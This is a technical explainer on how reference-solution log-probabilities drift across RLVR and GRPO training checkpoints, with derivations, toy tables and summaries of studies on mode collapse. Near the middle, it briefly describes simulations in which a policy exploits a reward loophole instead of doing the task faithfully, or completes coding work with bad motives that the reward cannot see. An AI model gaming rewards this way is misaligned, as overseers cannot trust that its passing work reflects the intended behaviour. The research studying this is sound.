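# Tracking the likelihood of fixed reference solutions across reinforcement-learning checkpoints

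## What is measured, and what counts as drift

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematics with a known final answer or code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes responses like the right ones more likely. Most of these problems have more than one right response. A map-colouring puzzle may have six valid colourings, and a problem with a single numerical answer can have thousands of different derivations. A reward for correctness gives all right responses the same score, but their probabilities still change during training, often by very different amounts, and a plot of accuracy does not show these changes.

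One way to track how the model changes during training is to fix a set of correct and incorrect written solutions in advance, then compute how likely the model is to produce each one at successive checkpoints.

### The probability of a solution

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up a response gives the probability of the whole response:

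π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model as a probability distribution over responses. The natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat makes the response about 2.7 times as likely.

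A solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −21 nats, or a probability of roughly seven in ten billion, so sampling will practically never produce that exact text. The model can still score it by teacher forcing, which means feeding in the text and reading off the probability of each next token. Training runs save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and scoring the same text at each checkpoint gives a curve of its log-probability over training. A reference solution is a text that is scored this way and never trained on, and the panel is the frozen collection of reference solutions.

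### How RLVR changes the policy

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for a simple arrangement in which a verification function pays a constant if the response is correct and nothing otherwise. Many runs now pair that reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). That paper scored responses with a trained reward model; in RLVR the checking program takes its place. One update goes roughly like this:

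1. For each problem, sample a group of responses (rollouts) from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Check each rollout and record its reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can push a token, and a penalty discourages distance from a reference model, normally the base model from which the run started.

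Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Both correct rollouts get +1.73 even if one uses the textbook method and the other uses an approach the model produces once in ten thousand tries. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that the gradient signal depends on whether a response is correct, not on how probability is spread among the correct ones. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

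Reference solutions almost never appear among the eight rollouts, and a correct solution that doesn't appear gets no advantage of its own. Its probability changes only because it depends on the same weights as the probabilities of the sampled responses, and because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

### A yardstick for zero drift

Reward-irrelevant drift is a change in the relative probabilities of solutions that earn the same reward. Measuring it requires a definition of zero drift, which the theory of the training objective provides.

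The standard objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

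π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the base model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute in practice. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, however, so it cancels when one divides the probability of a solution a by that of a solution b:

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

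Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this cancellation in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. The case r(a) = r(b) is useful for measuring drift because the exponential is then 1, so the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities is the same as in the base model for any value of β.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a toy case of five possible responses, three of them correct. The column for β = 0.5 comes from putting that value into the formula.

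| Response | Reward | Base model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Limit as β goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.388 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 | 0.18 | 0.317 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0 |

B is 2.2 times as likely as A in every column. At β = 0.5 each correct response has gained 0.57 nats and each incorrect one has lost 1.43. So a reference solution's log-probability can rise during training without drift. With zero drift, the log-probabilities of all the correct solutions to a problem rise or fall together, and so do those of the incorrect ones.

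The quantity to track is therefore the pair log-ratio, the log-probability of one reference solution minus that of another with the same reward:

L(t) = log π_t(a | x) − log π_t(b | x)

where π_t is the policy at checkpoint t. The drift of the pair is L(t) − L(0). Its expected value under the yardstick is zero, and any other value means that the policy has departed from the KL-regularised optimum.

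Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the same result as a null model. They point out that the ratios hold throughout training, as well as at the end, if each update multiplies every response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. That matters for a checkpoint study because few runs get close to the optimum. Actual training takes gradient steps on weights that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty, so it need not preserve the ratios. In their main experiment, a small transformer learned single-digit multiplication with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The checker rewarded the right answer and one designated wrong answer per problem. In the base model, the wrong answers held 12.8% of the rewarded probability, and under the null model they would have kept that share. When each wrong answer counted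 as correct on only one problem, training cut their share to 2.5%.

That study also gives a reason to compute drift separately for each prompt. A share pooled over all prompts is a weighted average, and training changes the weights because it raises the total probability of rewarded responses more on some prompts than on others. In the multiplication task, the pooled share moved by 0.057 under pure filtering, even though there was no drift on any prompt.

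Many current runs have no KL penalty, which is a fair objection to the yardstick. With β set to zero, the objective has no unique optimum. As Dymetman shows, a policy that always gives response A scores the same as one that spreads its answers like the last column of the table, as does any policy in between. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified setting with several equally good actions and one bad one. They show that training without a KL penalty makes the policy converge on one good action, whereas with the penalty the probabilities of the good actions end up proportional to their initial values. Drift in a run with no penalty is therefore not a failure to optimise the stated objective. The yardstick still has a clear meaning for such a run, because the last column is the base model with its wrong answers removed,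 and of all the fully correct distributions it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

Zero drift also does not guarantee variety. If the base model favours one correct solution over another by 99 to 1, a run with zero drift keeps that ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defect of the objective and alters the reward to correct it. On this view, a run with no drift can still have the wrong target. The pair log-ratio cannot settle whether it does, because it measures only change from the base model.

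### Irrelevant to which reward?

Two solutions belong in the same pair only if the reward used in the run gives them the same total. Correctness is often only part of that reward. Some runs add a bonus for putting the answer in a set format or a penalty for length, so two correct solutions can receive different totals. Under the ratio formula, even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the formula to show that as β goes to zero, the probability of any output with less than the best reward also goes to zero. To illustrate the scale, with β = 0.04, the penalty coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, a format bonus of 0.1 would shift the optimal log-ratio by 2.5 nats, a factor of about 12. That shift is a response to the reward and should not be counted as drift.

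Rewards for variety also make correct solutions score unequally. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained one model with an extra reward for each rollout that took a different route through a graph from the others in its group, so a rare correct route scored higher than a common one.

If the checker mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets the same reward as a right one. A shift in likelihood between the two is then reward-irrelevant in the sense used here, even if a user would care about it. Details of the update rule do not count as reward either. GRPO in its original form divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so it reinforces a short correct response more strongly per token than a long one with the same advantage. If a short solution gains on a long one for that reason,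 the gain is drift, because both earn the same reward.

### Four measurements

Panel likelihoods are the log-probabilities of the reference solutions at each checkpoint, and they are the only one of the four measurements that tracks specific solutions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), for example, scores 1,530 valid continuations, built by a solver program, at steps 25 and 275 of a run. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, whether over next tokens, final answers or types of solution. Distance from the base model, usually a KL divergence, measures how far the policy as a whole has moved, and its value depends on which of the two models supplies the samples. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with single-attempt success rate p.

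### Why the drift matters

The most direct harm is the loss of alternative solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose checker identifies the kind of solution in a response and whether it is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on five kinds of task with three algorithms. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct responses to the same problem were less likely to differ in kind after training. The base model had solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way, and after one form of training the count was as low as 22.

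Repeated sampling also helps less when the samples resemble each other. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on Python tasks with several hundred valid answers on average, and found between one and four distinct ones. These samples came from a finished model, so they don't show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning. Narrowness is harmless while the model's preferred answer is right, as it nearly always is for GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, but it becomes a problem when that answer stops working. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by cutting links in their graphs to remove some routes to the goal. Models trained by self-distillation, a related method that narrows the range of solutions more than GRPO does, had come to rely on the easy routes and failed the test entirely.

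The last concern is traits that nobody rewarded. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy with three possible actions, two of them equally good. Under exact updates, whichever good action started out more likely came to dominate. When the two started out equally likely, luck in the early samples could decide which one dominated. The group interprets the two actions as two ways of doing a task that differ in something the reward ignores, such as whether a model finishes its coding work with honest motives or with bad ones that happen to produce the same code. In that version of the simulation, the runs look identical on the training task but differ elsewhere. Geodesic says that toy models don't prove the same effect occurs in language models. Measurements across checkpoints could help to find out whether it does.

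## Why a solution's probability moves when the reward does not single it out

The gap between the log-probabilities of two correct solutions drifts during training for at least four reasons. Solutions the model already favours are sampled more often, so they are reinforced more. Small groups of rollouts add sampling noise. Training on other prompts changes the weights that all prompts share, and penalties on wrong answers also affect the probabilities of right ones. All four can operate in the same run, but they should produce different curves for a panel.

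### Self-reinforcement

The simplest model treats the policy as a list of whole solutions. Solution i has its own adjustable score, or logit, z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If solution i earns reward r_i, the mean reward is V = Σ_i p_i r_i. With rewards of 1 and 0, V is also the accuracy. The log-ratio of two solutions then changes as follows:

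1. Raising z_i slightly raises p_i and lowers all the other probabilities in proportion. The effect on the mean reward is ∂V/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − V).
2. Gradient ascent on V moves each logit at that rate, dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − V), in units of time that make the learning rate 1.
3. The softmax denominator cancels in a ratio, so log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b.
4. Subtracting the two rates gives d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = p_a (r_a − V) − p_b (r_b − V).
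5. If both solutions earn the same reward r, this becomes d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b)(r − V).

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains collapse using the general law in step 4. For the equal-reward case, Geodesic proves that the ratio keeps growing as long as some worse action remains. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves the same for a policy that mixes several complete behaviours, where training adjusts the mixing weights.

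Suppose p_a = 0.3, p_b = 0.1, V = 0.4 and r = 1, so a and b are the only correct solutions. The log-ratio of a to b grows at (0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 nats per unit of time. Both solutions have the same advantage, 0.6, but a appears three times as often among the rollouts, so its logit rises at 0.18 and b's at 0.06. As the gap grows, a is sampled even more often.

The choice of algorithm mostly changes how fast the probability moves. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.49 here, so 0.12 becomes 0.245. Dr. GRPO skips this division, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward instead. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that in this model the updates of all three point in the same direction on average. A plot of the log-ratio against accuracy, instead of training step, would therefore look the same for all three.

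The table follows the equations from the same starting point, with a single incorrect response holding the other 0.6.

| Accuracy | p_a | p_b | Ratio a to b | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 1.53 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 2.08 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 3.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 74 | 4.30 |

Solution b's probability rises until accuracy reaches about 70% and then falls, even though the solution is correct. On a panel, the probabilities of the less common correct solutions would rise early and fall later. More than two thirds of the log-ratio's growth comes after accuracy passes 90%, when an accuracy plot looks nearly flat.

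Growth also slows there, because the rate contains the factor r − V. Once every sample is correct, V equals 1, the factor is zero and the log-ratio stops moving. Real groups of rollouts also give no gradient when every response is correct, and at 99% accuracy only about 8% of groups of eight contain a mistake. A flat panel curve late in training may therefore mean only that the prompt no longer produces a gradient. This can happen to much of a training set. In the runs that d'Aliberti and colleagues used as controls, only 16% of updates on average contained both correct and incorrect responses.

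For two incorrect solutions, r is 0 and the rate becomes −(p_c − p_d) V. The sign has flipped, so the more common wrong answer becomes less likely relative to the rarer one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that probability among correct solutions concentrates on whichever was most likely at the start, while the incorrect solutions approach equal shares of a shrinking total probability. A panel needs both correct and incorrect solutions to show both effects.

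This model is hard to apply to literal texts because the probability of any one full-length text is so small that p_a − p_b is practically zero, and the equation predicts practically no movement. The theoretical papers avoid this by letting each entry in the list stand for a mode, meaning all the responses that use the same approach. Rad and colleagues define modes through a function that sorts complete texts into groups. A reference solution's probability will move with its mode's only if the network's weights tie the solution to the mode's other members. d'Aliberti and colleagues leave such ties out of their model, along with clipping, the KL penalty and the behaviour of the optimiser.

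Even a whole mode can become too rare to be pushed directly. The chance that a mode with probability p appears in a group of G rollouts is at most G × p. d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove that the average size of the push on its logit shrinks in proportion to p. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, a mode is at risk when its probability is well below 1/G, because most groups then contain no example of it and it loses probability whenever the others gain. With 16 rollouts per group, a mode at 0.5% appears in about one group in thirteen.

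### Sampling noise

A different model predicts no systematic drift at all. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, each type grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average:

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − V)

Dividing by p_i gives the growth rate of log p_i. Subtracting the rate for solution b from the rate for solution a cancels the V terms and gives d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = r_a − r_b, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays constant when the rewards are equal. This is the same zero-drift baseline as before, since every probability changes by a factor that depends only on the reward.

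Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, describe GRPO with this equation and conclude that correct solutions keep their initial proportions. Under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, they find that the log-ratio instead grows at a rate of (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct response. The solution that starts out more probable therefore comes to dominate. In their analysis, direct preference optimization pushes correct solutions towards equal probabilities.

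Keeping the initial proportions of correct solutions would require infinitely many rollouts. Suppose that two correct solutions are equally likely and that a group contains eight correct rollouts. The group has four of each only 27% of the time. Any other split raises the probability of one solution more than the other, and the next group is sampled from this altered policy, with nothing to restore the original ratio.

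Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. In their standard description, the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random draw of fixed size from the one before. A variant with no advantage wanders in frequency until it has either vanished or taken over the population, and then it stays there. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive the same equation for training on small batches:

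dp_i = F_i(p) dt + (1/√B) × (√p_i dW_i − p_i Σ_k √p_k dW_k)

F_i is the systematic part of the change, B is the batch size, and the dW terms are independent random noise. The sum inside the bracket keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The noise vanishes as p_i reaches zero, so a solution whose probability reaches zero does not come back. The policy ends up using only one or a few correct solutions, even though training never favoured them over the other correct ones.

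The two models make different predictions for repeated runs. In the pair with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, a holds 75% of the pair's total. Under pure noise, the expected value of that share never changes, so if one solution must eventually take everything, a does so in 75% of runs and b in 25%. Under self-reinforcement without noise, a takes everything in every run. Starting several runs from the same base model with different random seeds could therefore distinguish the models. Averages over seeds should use the share, exp(L)/(1 + exp(L)), rather than the log-ratio L, because under pure noise the mean of L drifts in favour of the leading solution.

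Noise also depends on the training settings in a testable way. According to Rad and colleagues, the typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so groups four times as large should halve it. For the same total learning, many small steps produce less scatter than a few large ones because independent errors partly average out.

In Geodesic's simulations from an equal start, the final policies varied widely when the learning rate was high and the batch small, and much less with a lower rate and a larger batch. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a larger simulation with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct responses that are equally likely at the start. Sampling alone made the two groups' probabilities diverge, generally by more when each update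 used fewer rollouts. However, the updates in both simulations act on logits, so chance only has to create an initial difference, which self-reinforcement then widens. The outcome is therefore not pure Wright–Fisher drift.

There is less evidence from actual language models. d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 and measured the chance that two correct responses differ in kind. At the end of training, it was 0.4% with groups of 16 and 0.8% with groups of 24. This is a weak test of the noise explanation, since the larger groups would reduce the fluctuations by only 18%.

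### Why the two models disagree

Both models describe GRPO with a reward for correctness, but in one the leading solution wins, while in the other the ratio stays the same. The results differ because the models parameterise the policy differently, and so differ in what counts as a step of a given size.

The matrix J = Diag(p) − p pᵀ converts small changes in logits into changes in the probabilities p. It also converts the vector of advantages A into the gradient of the mean reward with respect to the logits. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits therefore applies J twice, which gives dp/dt = J²A. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, which removes one factor of J and leaves dp/dt = JA, the replicator equation. Rad and colleagues compare the two and obtain the replicator version when each update carries a KL penalty for moving away from the policy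 just before it, rather than the usual penalty for distance from the base model.

In the worked example, ordinary gradient ascent moves the two logits at rates of 0.18 and 0.06, while the natural gradient moves both at 0.6. If training follows the replicator equation, the probability of solution b rises steadily with accuracy, to 0.175 at 70% and 0.225 at 90%, and the ratio between the two solutions' probabilities stays at 3.

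The models also make different predictions for solutions with unequal rewards. Geodesic simulated a policy that can complete a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a loophole that always works. When the loophole starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first and switches only after much more training. The general law in step 4 explains the delay. With probabilities of 0.30 for the faithful solution and 0.05 for the loophole, and no reward for anything else, V is 0.29. The faithful solution's logit rises at 0.153 per unit of time and the loophole's at 0.036, so the solution with the lower reward pulls further ahead. Under the replicator equation, the loophole gains on the faithful solution from the first step, at 0.2 nats per unit of time.

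A language model matches neither description exactly. It has no separate logit for each solution, only weights that all solutions share, and engineers normally train those weights with ordinary gradients and an optimiser such as Adam. Some self-reinforcement seems likely, because a common solution contributes more terms to the gradient and the update does not correct for how common it is, but the strength of the effect depends on the network. Geodesic lists the effect of other parameterisations among its open questions.

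Published results do not show whether self-reinforcement or neutral drift is responsible. d'Aliberti and colleagues found a loss of solution kinds, but both accounts predict this. Simulations written in logits cannot distinguish the two, because they assume the parameterisation that produces self-reinforcement. Scoring one panel across several seeds would give better evidence. The base model's favourites should come to dominate consistently under self-reinforcement, but only as often as their starting shares predict under neutral drift.

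### Interference from other prompts

A first-order approximation shows how the shared weights move a reference solution that is not among the rollouts. One update changes the weights by the learning rate η times the sum of each rollout's advantage A_k multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The effect on a reference solution y to prompt x is then approximately

Δ log π(y | x) ≈ η Σ_k A_k ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y_k | x_k)⟩

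The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. Each rollout's influence is the learning rate times its advantage times this inner product. The sum covers every rollout in the batch, whatever its prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses this kind of per-step influence as the basis for a general theory of training.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for single tokens in GRPO. The log-probability of a token in a rollout changes because of its own advantage and because of its overlap with all the other tokens in the batch. A reference solution is not in the batch, so only the overlap affects it. If a rollout with a positive advantage has a gradient that overlaps three times as much with solution a as with solution b, it raises the log-probability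 of a by three times as much, and the difference between the two log-probabilities changes.

Cheng and colleagues approximate the overlap using only the last layer of the network, where it is the product of two factors. The first is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions. The second is close to zero for most pairs of different tokens, but for two occurrences of the same token it is (1 − p)(1 − p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities that the model gives the token at each position. This second factor is 0.01 when both probabilities are 0.9 and 0.49 when both are 0.3. Most coupling is therefore between identical tokens to which the model gave low probabilities.

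They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring the effect on another token. Randomly chosen tokens had been raising that token's probability in about 50% of cases, compared with 75% for uncertain tokens identical to it when it was also uncertain. The effect is real but far from deterministic. Most of the change in a reference solution's log-probability should therefore come from its uncertain tokens, with little change in the confident stretches between them.

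Interference between prompts matters more as the training set grows. In a run with 10,000 prompts and 100 in each batch, each prompt comes up about once in 100 steps. If the run saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, a given prompt gets no direct training in about three of every four intervals between checkpoints, but updates from other prompts still change the shared weights at every step.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyzes a model that trains on many problems at once. A parameter that affects one problem receives only that problem's small part of the training signal, while a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one output format, receives the signal from every problem. Ding then trained a small transformer to compare sums of digits. The standard network could end training giving the same answer to every input. This never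 happened in a version whose design ruled out shifting all answers the same way, but it happened again when Ding added an adjustable shift of that kind.

Ding rewarded his networks for agreeing with their own majority vote. Runs in which a program checks the answers have the same coupling through shared weights, but they need not collapse. Over many steps, the influence formula predicted the outcome correctly in 71% of cases when applied to gradient overlaps in the initial network. Most errors underestimated collapse, partly because the overlaps changed during training.

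If interference occurs, a panel would show a solution's probability changing between two checkpoints even when its prompt was in none of the batches between them. For held-out prompts, interference is the only possible source of change. Solutions to unrelated problems would shift together if they share a format or a turn of phrase. With a log of the prompts in each batch, researchers can look for interference directly, and runs with random rewards offer a further check.

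### Negative gradients

GRPO also lowers the probability of incorrect rollouts, which can make correct solutions less likely. In the influence formula, an incorrect rollout has a negative advantage, so a correct solution with a similar gradient loses probability too.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this one question at a time. They used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and competition mathematics problems. For each question they did the following:

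1. Sample eight responses, and keep the question only if some are correct and some are not.
2. Start from the original weights and make a single GRPO update on that question.
3. Record the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses.
4. Start again from the original weights, set the negative advantages to zero, and repeat the update for comparison.

Deng and colleagues found that an update meant to reinforce correct responses raised the log-probability of some only slightly and lowered that of others. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, log-probability fell on a significant portion of the questions. Training on the positive advantages alone generally produced much larger gains, several times as large on many questions. On some questions, however, the mathematics-tuned Qwen model gained less without the penalties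 from negative advantages than with them.

The smallest gains in likelihood came on questions where the incorrect responses were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The correct response lists nine. An incorrect one follows the same steps but drops 29 from the final list and answers eight. GRPO penalises every token in the incorrect response, including the valid steps it shares with the correct one. The paper's theory links the size of the effect to how similar the model's internal states are at such tokens.

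The penalty on a near miss is largest when the model usually gets the question right. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.38 and the incorrect one has an advantage of −2.65. Displacement can therefore occur on problems that the model solves almost every time.

Removing the penalties lowered the Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.3 percentage points, from 41.1% with full GRPO to 39.8% with positive-only training. The model averaged 19.1% before any training. The difference is small and uneven, since about half of it comes from a single problem on a 30-question exam and positive-only training did better on one of the five benchmarks. It still shows that a larger increase in the likelihood of correct responses does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty only from the tokens that did the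 most harm to correct responses, the likelihoods improved and the average score rose to 41.9%.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. Correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt share much of their wording, and under full GRPO the opposing updates to shared tokens largely cancel out, leaving a net update that favours the tokens that distinguish successful responses. When they trained on positive rollouts alone, formatting and stock phrases received most of the boost. Some of the large likelihood gains in positive-only training may therefore come from such text, which would raise a solution's log-likelihood without making the model better at the problem.

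Deng and colleagues tracked responses that training had just directly reinforced. Reference solutions get no direct reinforcement, so the same penalties could lower their likelihood further. The correct solutions in a panel most at risk are those that share steps with the model's common mistakes. Their likelihood would stall or dip while accuracy rises, and the likelihood of the matching near-miss solutions would fall too.

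### The squeezing effect

Penalising a response can also lower the probability of solutions that have nothing in common with it. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and traces it to gradient steps that push down a response's probability when it is already low. The effect follows from the softmax. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of response i reduces its logit in proportion to 1 − p_i and raises the logit of every other response j in proportion to p_j, so the most likely of the other responses gets the largest rise.

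The table shows one such step, of size 1, for four responses.

| Response | Before | After a penalty on the least likely | After a penalty on the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Least likely | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising the least likely response lowers its probability by only 0.008, but the most likely response gains 0.103. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second and third responses, which received no penalty. Penalising the most likely response instead lowers its probability and raises that of every other response.

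Squeezing is therefore strongest when training penalises texts that the model would rarely produce, as is common in preference training on responses written in advance. GRPO penalises the model's own recent samples, which are seldom so unlikely, so squeezing should be weaker. Penalties can still have other side effects, since Deng and colleagues found lazy likelihood displacement with freshly sampled responses.

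If squeezing is occurring, the model's most probable solution rises on the panel while the others fall, whether they are correct or not. Self-reinforcement also widens the gap between the most probable solution and the other correct ones, but in the worked example the less common correct solution gained probability until accuracy reached about 70%. If the rarer correct solutions fall while accuracy is still low, that suggests penalties or interference from other prompts.

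## Choosing the reference solutions

The choice of reference solutions limits what the likelihood curves can show. It is safer to choose them before training starts. Researchers who keep their checkpoints can score new solutions after a run, but by then they know how the run went and may pick solutions that confirm what they expect. Each choice restricts the next, so the source of the solutions comes first, followed by the prompts, the groups, and the spread of starting likelihoods.

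### The probe responses of Ren and Sutherland

The method comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland wanted to know how training on one answer changes the probability of other answers. There are far too many possible answers to follow them all, so in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, a 2025 conference paper, they followed a few types. Ren gives the fullest account in his thesis:

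1. Draw 5,000 training examples from a preference dataset, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.
2. Set aside 500 of these examples as a probe set, while still training on them.
3. Collect up to 14 types of response to each probe prompt. They include the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, the model's own answer before training, preferred answers to other questions, a random English sentence and scrambled words.
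4. Fine-tune on the preferred answers and record the average log-probability of each type as training proceeds.

The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The preferred answers became steadily more likely and the scrambled text steadily less likely. Paraphrases of the preferred answers became more likely at first and then less likely, although they meant the same thing. The likelihood of preferred answers to other training questions kept rising even when they were paired with the wrong prompt, which Ren attributes to direct training on those answers with their own prompts. A probe set with only one of these types would have given a misleading picture of the run.

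Later work applied these ideas to reinforcement learning. Ren worked with Deng and colleagues on the single-update GRPO test described earlier. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) tracked the likelihood of four base-model responses per training prompt through full RLVR runs. *SPS* (2026) applies the squeezing effect to GRPO and evaluates intermediate checkpoints, but it tracks which questions the model can still solve, not the likelihood of fixed texts.

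### Where the solutions come from

A solution's source partly determines which way its probability will move. If the base model π₀ wrote the solutions, their average change in log-probability by checkpoint t is

E[log π_t(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π_t)

Solutions sampled from the base model lose likelihood on average, whatever the training rewarded, because their average change in log-likelihood by checkpoint t is −KL(π₀ ‖ π_t) and KL divergence is never negative. Solutions sampled from checkpoint t have gained an average of KL(π_t ‖ π₀) in log-likelihood since the start of training. Both results assume sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff for unlikely tokens.

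Keeping only the correct samples changes the formula. Let ρ be the total probability of a correct response, and let π⁺ be the policy restricted to correct responses. For correct base-model samples,

average change = log(ρ_t / ρ₀) − KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π_t⁺)

If accuracy on a problem rises from 40% to 80%, the average log-likelihood of these samples can rise by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. It rises by exactly that much if there is no drift among the correct solutions, and any shortfall measures that drift. The formula also works for other subsets, such as all correct solutions that use one method, if ρ is the subset's total probability.

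Both solutions in a pair should come from the same source. If one comes from a late checkpoint and the other from the base model, the log-ratio will tend to move towards the late-checkpoint solution because of how the pair was chosen. Two independent draws from the same source don't have this tendency.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* directly measures source bias. It compares a 7-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR-trained version on solutions written by each, splitting every solution at its first complete calculation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training lowered the likelihood of the opening relative to the rest by 0.23 nats per token in the base model's solutions and raised it by 0.11 in the trained model's solutions. The two changes also had opposite signs on the other five benchmarks. Source bias can explain the opposite signs, but not why the change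 was concentrated in the openings.

Base-model samples are still the best default because the bias is known exactly and the wording is natural for the model. However, they cannot supply correct solutions to problems the base model never solves, and they fail when the base model cannot produce the required format. In one run in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, under 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. When the format is the problem, an early checkpoint can supply the samples instead, and drift is measured from that checkpoint onwards.

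Samples from a late checkpoint show what the policy moved towards, but they may already have been fairly likely at the start. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more predictable responses. The test covered only two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model. A late checkpoint also doesn't exist before the run, so a panel frozen in advance has to use one from a pilot run.

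A solver program can list every valid solution, including ones the model never samples, but someone has to write the template that turns them into text. In the GRPO run in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, the openings of solver-built solutions already had an average negative log-likelihood of 6.8 nats per token at step 25, compared with 1.1 for the text that followed. If the likelihood of such an opening later falls, the model could be moving away from the route or from the template's phrasing.

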